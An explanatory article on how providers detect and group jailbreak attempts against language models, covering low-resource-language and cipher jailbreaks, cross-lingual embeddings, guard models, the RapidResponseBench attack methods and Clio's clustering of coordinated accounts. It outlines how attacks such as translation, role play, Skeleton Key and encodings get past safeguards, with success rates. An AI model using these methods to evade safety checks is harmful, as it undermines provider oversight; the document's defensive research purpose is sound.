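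A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training language models, however many people speak it. Researchers use different criteria to classify languages this way. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Languages below 0.1% count as low-resource and those above 1% as high-resource. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses a scheme that also takes into account labelled data, which is text that people have annotated for training. Its low-resource group includes about 94% of the world's languages but only 1.2 billion speakers.

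Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, is low-resource in the first scheme and medium-resource in the second, so two studies of "low-resource languages" may cover quite different languages.

### The 2023 experiments

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, four low-resource, four medium-resource and four high-resource. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and judged them by hand. GPT-4 answered less than 1% of the requests in English. It answered 79% in at least one of the low-resource languages, 22% in at least one of the medium-resource languages and 11% in at least one of the high-resource languages.

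These figures exaggerate the difference from English, because each translated request got four attempts instead of one. Translation into a single low-resource language worked for 16% to 53% of requests, depending on the language. In two of these languages, about two thirds of the replies were neither refusals nor useful answers. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request.

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages to build the MultiJail test set. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the requests in English, 4% in high- and medium-resource languages, and 10% in low-resource languages. The figure rose to 23% when a request was counted if it got an unsafe answer in any of three low-resource languages, still far below the other study's 79%. The two studies used different requests, languages and translators, so it isn't clear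 what caused the gap.

### Current models and guard models

Many newer models are about as safe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was less than one percentage point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. It was much larger for some open models, at 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 points for a small version of Llama 3.1.

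Some models are now less safe in English than in any other language tested. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail ten times on each of 61 configurations of models from five families. English produced more unsafe answers than any other language in 22 configurations, 16 of which were versions of Grok. Failure to understand the other languages explains little of this, since only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed incomprehension. Answers in low-resource languages varied more between runs, so a single run can be misleading.

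Lee and colleagues' main test compared English and Korean versions of requests about threats to national security and public safety. Harm scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean on a 100-point scale. This may be partly because disguises written for English work less well in translation. When they made the requests without disguises, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones.

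Guard models still tend to do worse in low-resource languages. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them, mostly on harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 classified 82% of prompts correctly in high-resource languages and 76% in low-resource ones. PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages, fell from 94% to 79%, and WildGuard fell from 81% to 44%. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, also found that every family of guard models scored highest in English.

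Grouping is still needed when models get better at refusing, because a provider may want to know that five refused prompts in five languages were attempts at the same request.

### Why word matching fails

"Please explain how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at home" could be translated into Swahili as "Tafadhali eleza jinsi ya kuziba pancha ya baiskeli nyumbani". The two sentences share no three-word sequence, so their Jaccard index is 0. Swahili borrowed "baiskeli" and "pancha" from the English "bicycle" and "puncture", but the spellings differ, so a word matcher doesn't match them to the English words. Names, numbers, web addresses and program code often stay the same in translation, so the overlap between a longer prompt and its translation can be slightly above zero.

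Word matching still works within one language, as it does within one cipher. If an attacker sent several slightly different versions of one request in each of 12 languages, word matching would therefore produce 12 clusters with nothing to connect them.

### Training embeddings on translations

Multilingual embedding models can make that connection because their developers train them on pairs of translated sentences. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, describe Google's LaBSE, which covers 109 languages and learned from six billion such pairs. During training, the model receives a batch of pairs and has to pick out each sentence's translation from all the translations in the batch. The training process minimises this quantity:

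L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₙ exp φ(xᵢ, yₙ)]

N is the number of pairs, yᵢ is the translation of sentence xᵢ, and φ is the similarity of two embeddings. Suppose a batch contains only the tyre sentence and a sentence about bread, each with its Swahili translation. If the tyre sentence has a similarity of 5 to its own translation and 3 to the bread translation, the fraction in brackets is e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 0.88. Training pushes this towards 1 by moving the tyre sentence closer to its own translation and away from the bread translation.

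Feng and colleagues also subtracted a fixed margin from the score of each correct pair during training, so that the model had to learn to score the right translation well above the others. On a test using United Nations documents, models trained without a margin found the right translation about 60% of the time, while the best model trained with one found it nearly 90% of the time.

### Accuracy on rare languages

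LaBSE is less accurate in languages with less training data. Feng and colleagues had it search for the English translations of up to 1,000 sentences in each of 112 languages. It was right 95.3% of the time for 14 major languages and 83.7% for all 112. For the more than 30 languages with no training data, the average was 60.5%. Nearly a third of those scored above 75%, perhaps because they resemble languages LaBSE was trained on, but seven scored below 25%.

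Newer models cover far more languages. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta model trained on more than 4,200 languages and dialects. In tests on Bible text in 1,560 languages, it made a fifteenth as many search errors as earlier models. But a provider might not be using a model of this kind, and Janeiro and colleagues point out that general-purpose embedding models, which do well on many other tasks, don't align languages as closely.

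Finding a translation among unrelated sentences is easier than telling it apart from a sentence with a slightly different meaning. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task on more than 275 languages. In one example, a model has to match a Romansh sentence to "The doctor believes the treatment works" rather than "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". Models tended to score higher on languages with more training data, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.73 on two test sets. Accuracy was about 16% lower on paragraphs than on sentences in one of the sets, which suggests that matching may also be less accurate for jailbreaks that run to hundreds of words.

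### One threshold for every language

These gaps make it hard to choose a single similarity threshold. *SEA-BED* (2025), a study of Southeast Asian languages, found that one version of the embedding model multilingual E5 gave translated sentences a similarity of 0.97 for Indonesian and Malay but 0.92 for Thai and Vietnamese. A threshold of 0.95 would tend to link the Indonesian and Malay translations but miss the Thai and Vietnamese ones. Unrelated sentences scored 0.75 to 0.81, so a threshold of 0.75 would link many unrelated prompts. Another model gave translations between Indonesian and Filipino a similarity of only 0.46, so either threshold would miss most of them.

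The high scores for unrelated sentences come largely from something that all of E5's embeddings share. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) averaged the same model's embeddings of 10,000 English sentences and got a vector of length 0.85. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, they would cancel out and the average would be close to zero. For embeddings of length 1, the mean cosine similarity of random pairs equals the squared length of this average:

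mean cos(u, v) = ‖μ‖² ≈ 0.85² ≈ 0.72

Two random sentences therefore score about 0.72 even when they have nothing in common. Adding nine other languages barely changed the average, so the shared part comes mostly from the model and not from any one language. A provider can subtract this shared part from every embedding, but that won't correct for languages the model handles poorly.

Researchers who collect translations from the web often use a relative score instead, which divides the similarity of two sentences by their average similarity to their nearest neighbours. *Linguistic Entity Masking to Improve Cross-Lingual Representation of Multilingual Language Models* (2025) uses such a score because it gives fewer false matches than plain cosine similarity. A translated pair with a similarity of 0.60 and a neighbour average of 0.40 scores 1.5, while an unrelated pair with a similarity of 0.80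 and a neighbour average of 0.79 scores about 1.01.

This score would need adjusting for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak family can contain hundreds of similar prompts, whereas a sentence usually has only one translation in a collection. If a prompt's nearest neighbours are all from its own family, even a correct pair scores about 1. Taking the neighbours from a fixed set of harmless prompts in the same languages might avoid this.

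### Clusters that follow language

Embeddings can also group prompts by language, whatever they ask for. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) passed the same sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French through a language model and compared its internal activity. In some layers, each language formed a clear cluster, and the Spanish and Portuguese clusters were closer to each other than to the French one.

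Harmful requests can also cluster by language. *CREST* (2025) translated MultiJail into 100 languages and computed embeddings with XLM-R, a multilingual language model. A map of requests in 11 of the languages showed two clusters, which matched groups of related languages. However, XLM-R is a poor choice for grouping by content because its training doesn't involve comparing whole sentences. Feng and colleagues note that it found the right translation only 57% of the time on a set of 37 languages.

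In some low-resource languages, all the embeddings are also close together, which makes prompts harder to separate. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) found that different image captions had an average similarity of 0.62 in the most tightly packed low-resource language, compared with at most 0.44 in the high-resource ones. A provider that grouped prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.6 could end up with one large cluster for that language and sensible clusters for the high-resource ones. Removing the direction that distinguishes one language from another didn't spread the captions out.

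Training an embedding model on examples of correct groups can help it group text across languages. *Claim2Vec* (2026) uses this approach to cluster fact-checked claims, many of which circulate in several languages. The training improved multilingual clusters much more than single-language ones. Error rates remained higher for some languages, including Macedonian, Hebrew and Slovak. To train a model this way, a provider would need jailbreaks already grouped across languages.

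### Translating before grouping

Translating every prompt into English first would let a provider use its English tools, including word matching, embeddings and guard models that work best in English. Prompts could no longer cluster by their original language, and reviewers could compare them without knowing those languages. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on jailbreaks.

Translating a prompt back into English restores its meaning better than its wording. The Swahili sentence could become "Please explain how to patch a bicycle puncture at home". This sentence and the original English share only two of their 15 distinct word sequences, so the Jaccard index rises from 0 to 0.13, still well below a threshold of 0.5. English embeddings should easily handle the difference in wording. Using the same translation program for every prompt would also help, because near-duplicates in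 one language should usually remain near-duplicates in English.

Translation errors are a bigger problem, and a request may be mistranslated twice if the attacker also used a translation program. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 sometimes mistook a request about a computer script for one about a play script. A translation program could make the same mistake and send the prompt to the wrong cluster. Even MultiJail, which native speakers translated and checked, contains some severe mistranslations, according to Zhang, Patel and colleagues. They found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the differences in how individual requests fared across languages, so serious errors seem to be rare in careful human translations.

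Machine translation is much less reliable for the rarest languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports a score of 13.67 out of 100 for N'Ko, a West African language, even after adding more training text. The score measures overlap with a human translation. Translation into English is improving, though. Janeiro and colleagues report that their model beat all earlier ones by an average of 15 points on this scale across 1,560 languages.

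The cost of translation is manageable. Yong and colleagues gave Google's 2023 price as two cents per 1,000 characters, so translating a million 500-character prompts would have cost $10,000. A provider could save money by translating only prompts in languages that its embedding model handles badly. It could also keep the original text, so that a bad translation doesn't break up a cluster that word matching had already found.

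### Mixed-language prompts

Some prompts contain more than one language. Deng and colleagues put a popular English role-play jailbreak in front of requests in English and their translations into nine other languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 28% of the English requests and to an average of 41% of the translated ones.

Prompts like these are easy to group by method because they all contain the same long English template, so word matching will put them in one family whatever language the request is in. The goal of each request is harder to identify. An embedding of the whole prompt mostly reflects the English part, and may leave out the request if the embedding model cuts off long texts. Feng and colleagues trained LaBSE on passages of at most 128 tokens, which is shorter than many role-play jailbreaks.

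If a prompt combines English text with a request in another language, a translation program that identifies only one language per prompt might label it all as English and leave the request untranslated. Working sentence by sentence would avoid this and let the provider compare the English text and the request separately. It wouldn't help much when someone switches languages within a sentence. Many bilingual people write this way every day, so mixing languages is not in itself a sign of an attack.

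### OMNIGUARD

Verma and colleagues avoid both translation and a separate embedding model by using the internal activity of the model that receives the prompt. Their detector, OMNIGUARD, first looks for the layer where a sentence and its translation are most alike compared with sentences that don't match. The measure is called the U-Score:

U = mean cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − mean cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the model's representation of an English sentence, averaged over its tokens. lᵢ is the representation of its translation, and lⱼ is that of a different sentence in the other language. If translated pairs have an average similarity of 0.7 and mismatched pairs 0.4, the U-Score is 0.3. Verma and colleagues calculated it for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using 53 natural languages and 20 encodings such as Base64. Layer 57 of 81 scored highest for natural languages.

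They then trained a small classifier on that layer to label prompts as harmful or harmless, using 2,800 English examples and their translations into about half of the languages and encodings. On four test sets, the classifier averaged 73% accuracy with layer 57 and 59% with the last layer.

OMNIGUARD correctly classified 88% of prompts in high-resource languages and 86% in low-resource ones, a much smaller gap than PolyGuard's. On languages and encodings left out of its training, it averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 75% for a version of PolyGuard trained on the same languages and encodings. It is also fast, because the model has already done most of the computation when the classifier runs.

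Most of the translated test sets contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On the two sets that also include harmless text, OMNIGUARD scored 77% and 75%, slightly below PolyGuard's 78% and 77%.

OMNIGUARD's accuracy on encoded text was 73%, compared with 21% for PolyGuard and 25% for Llama Guard 3. The strictest version of another guard model, AegisGuard, reached 83%, possibly by flagging anything that looked strange. Fourteen of the 20 encodings were Caesar ciphers with different shifts, and OMNIGUARD had trained on six of them, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ciphers. The U-Score was much lower for encodings than for natural languages, so the model doesn't seem to represent an encoded sentence much like the original, even when the classifier correctly flags it as harmful.

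OMNIGUARD detects harmful prompts but doesn't group them, so a request about fraud and one about weapons get the same label. A provider could try clustering the representations from layer 57, since the U-Score is higher for layers where translations are close together, but Verma and colleagues didn't test this.

A high U-Score doesn't guarantee good clusters, either, because it compares English sentences only with sentences in another language. If unrelated English prompts had an average similarity of 0.8 in the example above, they would be closer to each other than to their own translations, and the prompts would cluster by language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the patterns that models use to represent harm in English. Direct translations and versions adapted to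 local culture were much closer to each other, so prompts with the same goal may form one group in English and another in each low-resource language.

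## Blocking an attack method after one example

When a provider has only one example of an attack method, a language model can write similar prompts. The provider can then train a safeguard on these imitations instead of waiting for more attacks. *Rapid Response*, by researchers at Anthropic, New York University and the research programme MATS, calls generating the imitations "proliferation". It introduces RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that tests whether one example of a method is enough to block attacks that use the same method for other goals.

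### Six methods and their variants

The researchers made jailbreaks with six methods that don't need access to the target model's weights. They also made a variant of each method to imitate attackers who adapt after a provider blocks the original.

| Method | Original form | Altered variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the request | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
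| ReNeLLM | Puts the request inside a table or program for the target model to complete | Puts it inside a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the target model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for a particular opening |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Puts many sample conversations before the request | Uses more samples |
| Crescendo | An attacker model approaches the subject over several messages | Encodes the messages in leetspeak or Base64 |
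| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

The set covers model-written and encoded attacks, but not optimised suffixes or requests translated in full into a rare language. Some variants also differ much more from the original than others. A many-shot prompt with extra samples looks much like a shorter one, while a message in Morse code shares no letters with one in a Caesar cipher.

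The training examples, the main test and the test on variants each use a different set of 100 harmful requests. A defence therefore has to detect either the attack method or harmful requests in general, because it can't succeed by matching requests from the training examples.

The attacks targeted GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The guard model Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts for all three. A separate judge model decided whether an answer was harmful. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so the researchers left out that combination.

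### Proliferation

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for proliferation. They gave it one observed jailbreak and a new harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a prompt that applied that strategy to the new request. It made 1,000 attempts per attack method, spread evenly over different requests.

Suppose a provider has seen only "You are a retired mechanic teaching an evening class. Please explain how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at home". The model might describe the strategy as giving the chatbot the role of a teacher, then write a new example, "You are a former baker running a weekend course. Please explain how to bake rye bread in a gas oven". The two prompts share three of their 33 distinct three-word sequences, so their Jaccard index is 0.09. Word matching would not group them, but a classifier trained on hundreds of such prompts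 could learn what those prompts have in common.

The provider doesn't have to group the observed attacks before proliferating them. The researchers assumed that a defence can't distinguish one method from another, so they gave the model one example at a time. A provider with five observed jailbreaks can proliferate each one separately, without knowing whether they use one method or five.

The variety of the new prompts mattered. When the researchers trained the best defence on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, using as many prompts as with proliferation, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the original methods and their variants. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per method, this fell to about 1.3%.

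Using a better model to write the prompts helped less. The researchers tried models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The best defence's remaining attack success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily with each step up. The other defences hardly benefited.

### Wording, embeddings and fine-tuning compared

All five defences in the benchmark use the same observed jailbreaks and the same variants generated from them, so they offer a rare comparison of different ways of recognising an attack method.

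The defence based on wording uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that can leave some words open. For each jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five attempts to write a pattern that matched it but no known harmless prompts. The system then blocked any prompt that matched a pattern. For the mechanic prompt, a pattern could be "You are a retired", then any word, then "teaching an evening class". This would also match a retired baker teaching an evening class, but not the former baker running a weekend course.

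Another defence is a classifier that works on embeddings. It uses logistic regression, which turns an embedding v into the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · v + b is 2, the probability is about 0.88, and if it is −2, the probability is about 0.12. Training doesn't change the embedding model, so the classifier can use only the information already in the embeddings.

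Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the guard model. The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks, most of them proliferated, and an equal number of harmless prompts. The guard could therefore learn new features of the text that separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. They then set its threshold so that it refused the same share of prompts in the training data as before.

The remaining two defences combine similarity with a language model's judgment. The first finds the five known jailbreaks whose embeddings are most similar to that of a new prompt and gives them to Llama Guard 2 as examples. The second ends the prompt with a reminder about the model's principles, chosen because it worked on similar jailbreaks.

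Fine-tuning did best, cutting attack success by an average of 99.6% on the original methods and 93.6% on the altered variants after one observed example per method. Regular expressions also did well on the original methods, cutting attack success more than 15-fold, but did much worse on the variants. This is expected for variants that misspell words or insert random characters, since a single changed letter can stop a pattern from matching.

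The embedding classifier also got much worse on the variants, while showing the guard similar examples held up better. The reminders sometimes worked better on the variants than on the original methods. Every defence increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts, but fine-tuning increased them the least.

These results don't prove that embeddings are a poor basis for grouping by method. The researchers used a small embedding model with about 23 million parameters, while Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion and was already trained to recognise harmful requests. They also weighted each harmless prompt five times as heavily as a jailbreak when training the embedding classifier, which would make it block fewer prompts. A larger embedding model might have come closer to Llama Guard 2's results.

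It's also unclear how much of the fine-tuned guard's success comes from recognising attack methods. Every jailbreak in its training data asked for something harmful, and the harmless prompts were ordinary messages from WildChat. The guard could have learned to detect harmful goals despite a disguise, or to block any disguise, as Claude 3 Haiku did with ciphers. WildChat probably contains too few disguised harmless requests for the false-positive rate to distinguish these two possibilities.

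### PAIR and Cipher

Of the six methods, PAIR and Cipher are the closest to the attacks that are hardest to group by wording. The fine-tuned guard's average attack success rate of 1.3% could hide a higher rate for either method, but the average limits how high that rate could be. If every attack that got past the guard had used Cipher, Cipher's success rate would have been about six times the average, or roughly 8%. If every one had used the Morse code variant, that variant's rate would have been about 16%. The same maximums apply to PAIR and its variant, though the two methods can't both have reached them.

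Proliferation suits PAIR well because one language model is imitating prompts written by another. In an example that the researchers considered faithful, the new prompt framed its request as part of a film script, as PAIR often does. The training set may therefore resemble the output of further PAIR runs. But one observed prompt shows only one framing, and PAIR also uses others, such as appeals to authority. The guard needs other examples to detect those, unless it can detect them already.

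Cipher was harder to imitate. In one example that the researchers considered unfaithful, the model wrote in ASCII codes, but the decoded text was a muddled question that only loosely matched the assigned request. Such an example can still teach a guard to recognise long strings of numbers. It's less useful for recognising Morse code, because it lacks the readable instructions that CipherChat puts around an encoded request, which are the main thing ASCII and Morse code prompts have in common.

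The target models might also partly explain a low success rate for Cipher. Cipher must have worked at least occasionally on all three, since the only combination the researchers dropped for never succeeding was many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o. However, small open models from that period were bad at reading ciphers, so Cipher may have rarely succeeded on Llama and Mistral even without a defence.

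### What the benchmark takes for granted

The researchers knew which method had produced each jailbreak and gave every defence the same number of examples from each method. The defences benefited from this balance, though they didn't need the method labels. A provider collecting real attacks might find 25 copies of a popular role-play prompt and no encoded requests. Near-duplicate matching would let the provider generate variants of one prompt from each cluster instead of spending most of its effort on the popular one.

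The benchmark also assumes that the provider can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards by examining the answers. The experiments treated the judge model's verdict as correct by definition. A real provider could easily miss an answer that is written in cipher or that looks harmless without the rest of the project, and it can't generate variants of a jailbreak it hasn't noticed. By the time it notices, the harm may already have happened. *Rapid Response* acknowledges that the approach works better when each failure does little damage than when a single answer could be catastrophic.

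All the guarded models date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models can read many more encodings, so attackers have more variants to choose from. The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a prompt until it got past the retrained guard.

The fine-tuned guard gives a prompt a score but doesn't show which observed jailbreak it resembles. Two of the weaker defences give more information. A matching regular expression can be traced to the prompt it was written for, and the search for similar examples returns five known jailbreaks. A provider could use fine-tuning to block attacks and one of these two defences to sort them for review.

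### Jailbreak types with no examples

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested whether a provider can detect a method it has no example of by leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data at a time. They combined the 1,405 forum jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues with 78 others and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

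| Type left out of training | Share of its prompts detected |
|---|---|
| Character role play | 96% |
| Claiming that the model is a superior version | 100% |
| Claiming to switch on a privileged mode | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

These rates are less impressive than they look because the omitted types weren't entirely new to the classifier. The three types in the middle of the table all involve pretending that the model has special privileges, so leaving one out still left two similar types in the training data. Detection was worst for ethical appeals, which have the least in common with the other types. In addition, a model assigned most of the type labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some prompts of the omitted type probably stayed in the training data under another label.

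Hawkins and colleagues also compared detection methods on known types of jailbreak. Fine-tuned BERT caught 98% of jailbreaks, and the best classifier based on word frequencies caught 96%. Classifiers that used embeddings from BERT without fine-tuning caught only 73% to 81%. The original methods in RapidResponseBench ranked in the same order, with fine-tuning first, wording second and embeddings third. But BERT's original training doesn't teach it to compare whole texts, so this is another weak test of what embeddings can do.

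Word frequencies probably work so well because forum jailbreaks often use the same words, such as "OpenAI", "ethics", "guidelines" and "dan", even when their methods differ. A request in Base64 or Zulu contains none of these words, and an attacker model can write jailbreaks without them. Hawkins and colleagues left out prompts in other languages and prompts made of random characters, so their results apply only to new types of readable English jailbreak.

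### Rapid response in use

Anthropic adopted proliferation for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to attack an earlier system. Anthropic split the prompts by date, proliferated the earlier half and trained a classifier on the results. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

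Splitting by date is more realistic than drawing training and test examples from the same six methods, because it tests the classifier on whatever people tried next. However, both halves came from the same exercise, and people who find a working method tend to keep using it, so many of the later prompts may have used methods from the first half.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. It also flagged more harmless text, and its false-positive rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless advanced biology could fix this, but it expected some future attacks to get past such defences entirely. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic set a target of strengthening its classifiers against a newly discovered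 jailbreak within days to weeks.

Providers also need to check the examples they train on, because *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can corrupt a classifier that learns from their prompts.

Some evidence from outside the laboratories suggests that changing a defence after a successful attack helps against other attacks from the same family. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another's defences with prompt injection. Later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time when a player left a breached defence unchanged, and less often when the player changed it. To check that the attacks hadn't become weaker, the study looked at 203 breaches in which the same family was also attacking other players before and after the change. Those breaches mostly involved heavily used families, so the result may not hold for rare ones.

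Someone still has to notice that a method is new. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) automates this by training a small classifier to flag prompts that don't resemble the unsafe prompts it has been trained on, then updating it on the jailbreaks it finds. This could alert a provider to a new cipher, but wouldn't distinguish the cipher from other unfamiliar attacks.

Staff at the security company Sangfor collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the techniques vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. Staff write a description of each technique and supply at least 30 examples, which a language model agent uses to generate training data. People therefore decide which examples belong together, and they supply far more than the single example in RapidResponseBench.

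Sangfor automates the search for new kinds of harmful goal, such as getting help with illegal gambling, which users often request in ordinary language. The system scores how unusual each conversation is compared with its training data and keeps those that score higher than 99% of the training conversations. If live traffic resembled the training data, this would pick out about 10,000 conversations in every million, so the system would need a further check to separate harmful new subjects from harmless ones. Each time Sangfor adds a new category to the training data, the system recalculates the threshold, and conversations about that subject stop counting as unusual.

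## Grouping by the goal of the request, across accounts

A rewritten, translated or encoded request may share no wording with the original but still have the same goal. A provider can have a language model describe the goal of each prompt, then group the prompts by the similarity of their descriptions instead of their wording. The groups can include prompts from many accounts, which helps when an attacker spreads attempts across several.

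### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations with Claude. First, a model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. It writes at most two sentences in English and leaves out names and other personal details. Anthropic instructs it to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about harmful subjects.

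An embedding model then turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into clusters. The provider chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its descriptions, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance between the descriptions and their centres:

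S = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of a description and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster.

Linking pairs above a threshold can leave a prompt ungrouped. K-means, however, puts every conversation in a cluster even if it fits badly, so an unusual attack could end up among unrelated requests. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the method can group rare topics poorly and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

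Next, a stronger model names each cluster. It reads 50 descriptions from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so the name reflects what sets the cluster apart. To build a hierarchy, the system groups similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and the model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. It then removes duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to one of those that remain, and renames the categories to fit their contents. A cluster about flat tyres might go under bicycle repairs, which might go under household repairs.

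Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, of which $45 was for writing the descriptions.

### How accurate the groups are

Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their descriptions and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the description left out some requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is the right choice when looking for jailbreaks.

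The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there, so precision was high. This check can't measure recall, and Tamkin and colleagues note that several clusters may describe the same behaviour.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole Clio system on artificial conversations whose subjects they knew. It put 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations in the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for guessing. It put 84% of 19,488 conversations on harmful or unethical subjects in the right one of 18 categories. They think Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop, because it affected both the test conversations and the descriptions. Some of the harmful categories also overlapped.

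The ordinary conversations were in 15 languages, and accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. The describing model has to process each language, but it writes every description in English, so the embedding model doesn't have to place texts in different languages close together, as the multilingual models in the section on translation do. The test didn't include languages as scarce in training data as Zulu, and Tamkin and colleagues report accuracy by language only for the ordinary conversations.

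Choosing one of 20 broad categories is also easier than recognising that two prompts are versions of the same request. A system could correctly put questions about flat tyres and dripping taps under household repairs, but a provider looking for repeated attempts at one goal would need to separate the two questions.

### Coordinated accounts

Clio found several kinds of abuse that were hard to see in a single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts were used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. In another cluster, prompts from many accounts had an identical, complex structure and were used for sexually explicit role play. A third investigation found accounts being used to resell access to Claude.

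Tamkin and colleagues say several of these attempts used formats that would have evaded simple text matching. Word matching might still have caught the identical prompt structure. Staff reviewed the conversations before acting, because Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on a cluster.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, reports that the ordinary, privacy-preserving version removes small clusters, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic keeps these clusters when it uses Clio for safety, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. A provider that applied the ordinary version's size limit to jailbreaks would lose most of the small families that make up the long tail.

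The clusters also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A single error could be an accident, so a provider can learn more about what to correct from a cluster of similar errors.

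Anthropic has since used Clio in misuse investigations that ended with banned accounts. A shared goal can also connect people who work in different ways. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operators whom Anthropic suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Each appeared to use their own tools and workflows, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation.

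Providers can also connect accounts through evidence outside the prompts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it accuses of harvesting Claude's answers. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. This evidence works even if nobody can read the prompts, but it can't connect unrelated people with the same goal.

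### Describing a disguised prompt

Prompts that share no words can still have similar descriptions, because a description can state the goal of a request without including its disguise. The table shows how a model might describe four harmless prompts. The last column would come from a separate question about the method each prompt uses.

| Prompt | Description of the goal | Description of the method |
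|---|---|---|
| A retired mechanic teaching an evening class explains how to fix a flat bicycle tyre | Repair a flat bicycle tyre | Role play |
| The tyre sentence in Swahili | Repair a flat bicycle tyre | Translation |
| The tyre sentence in a letter-for-letter cipher | Repair a flat bicycle tyre | Cipher |
| A retired mechanic teaching an evening class explains how to bake rye bread | Bake rye bread | Role play |

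Grouping by goal would put the first three prompts together, while grouping by method would pair the first with the last. Real descriptions would vary in wording, so Clio compares their embeddings instead of looking for exact matches.

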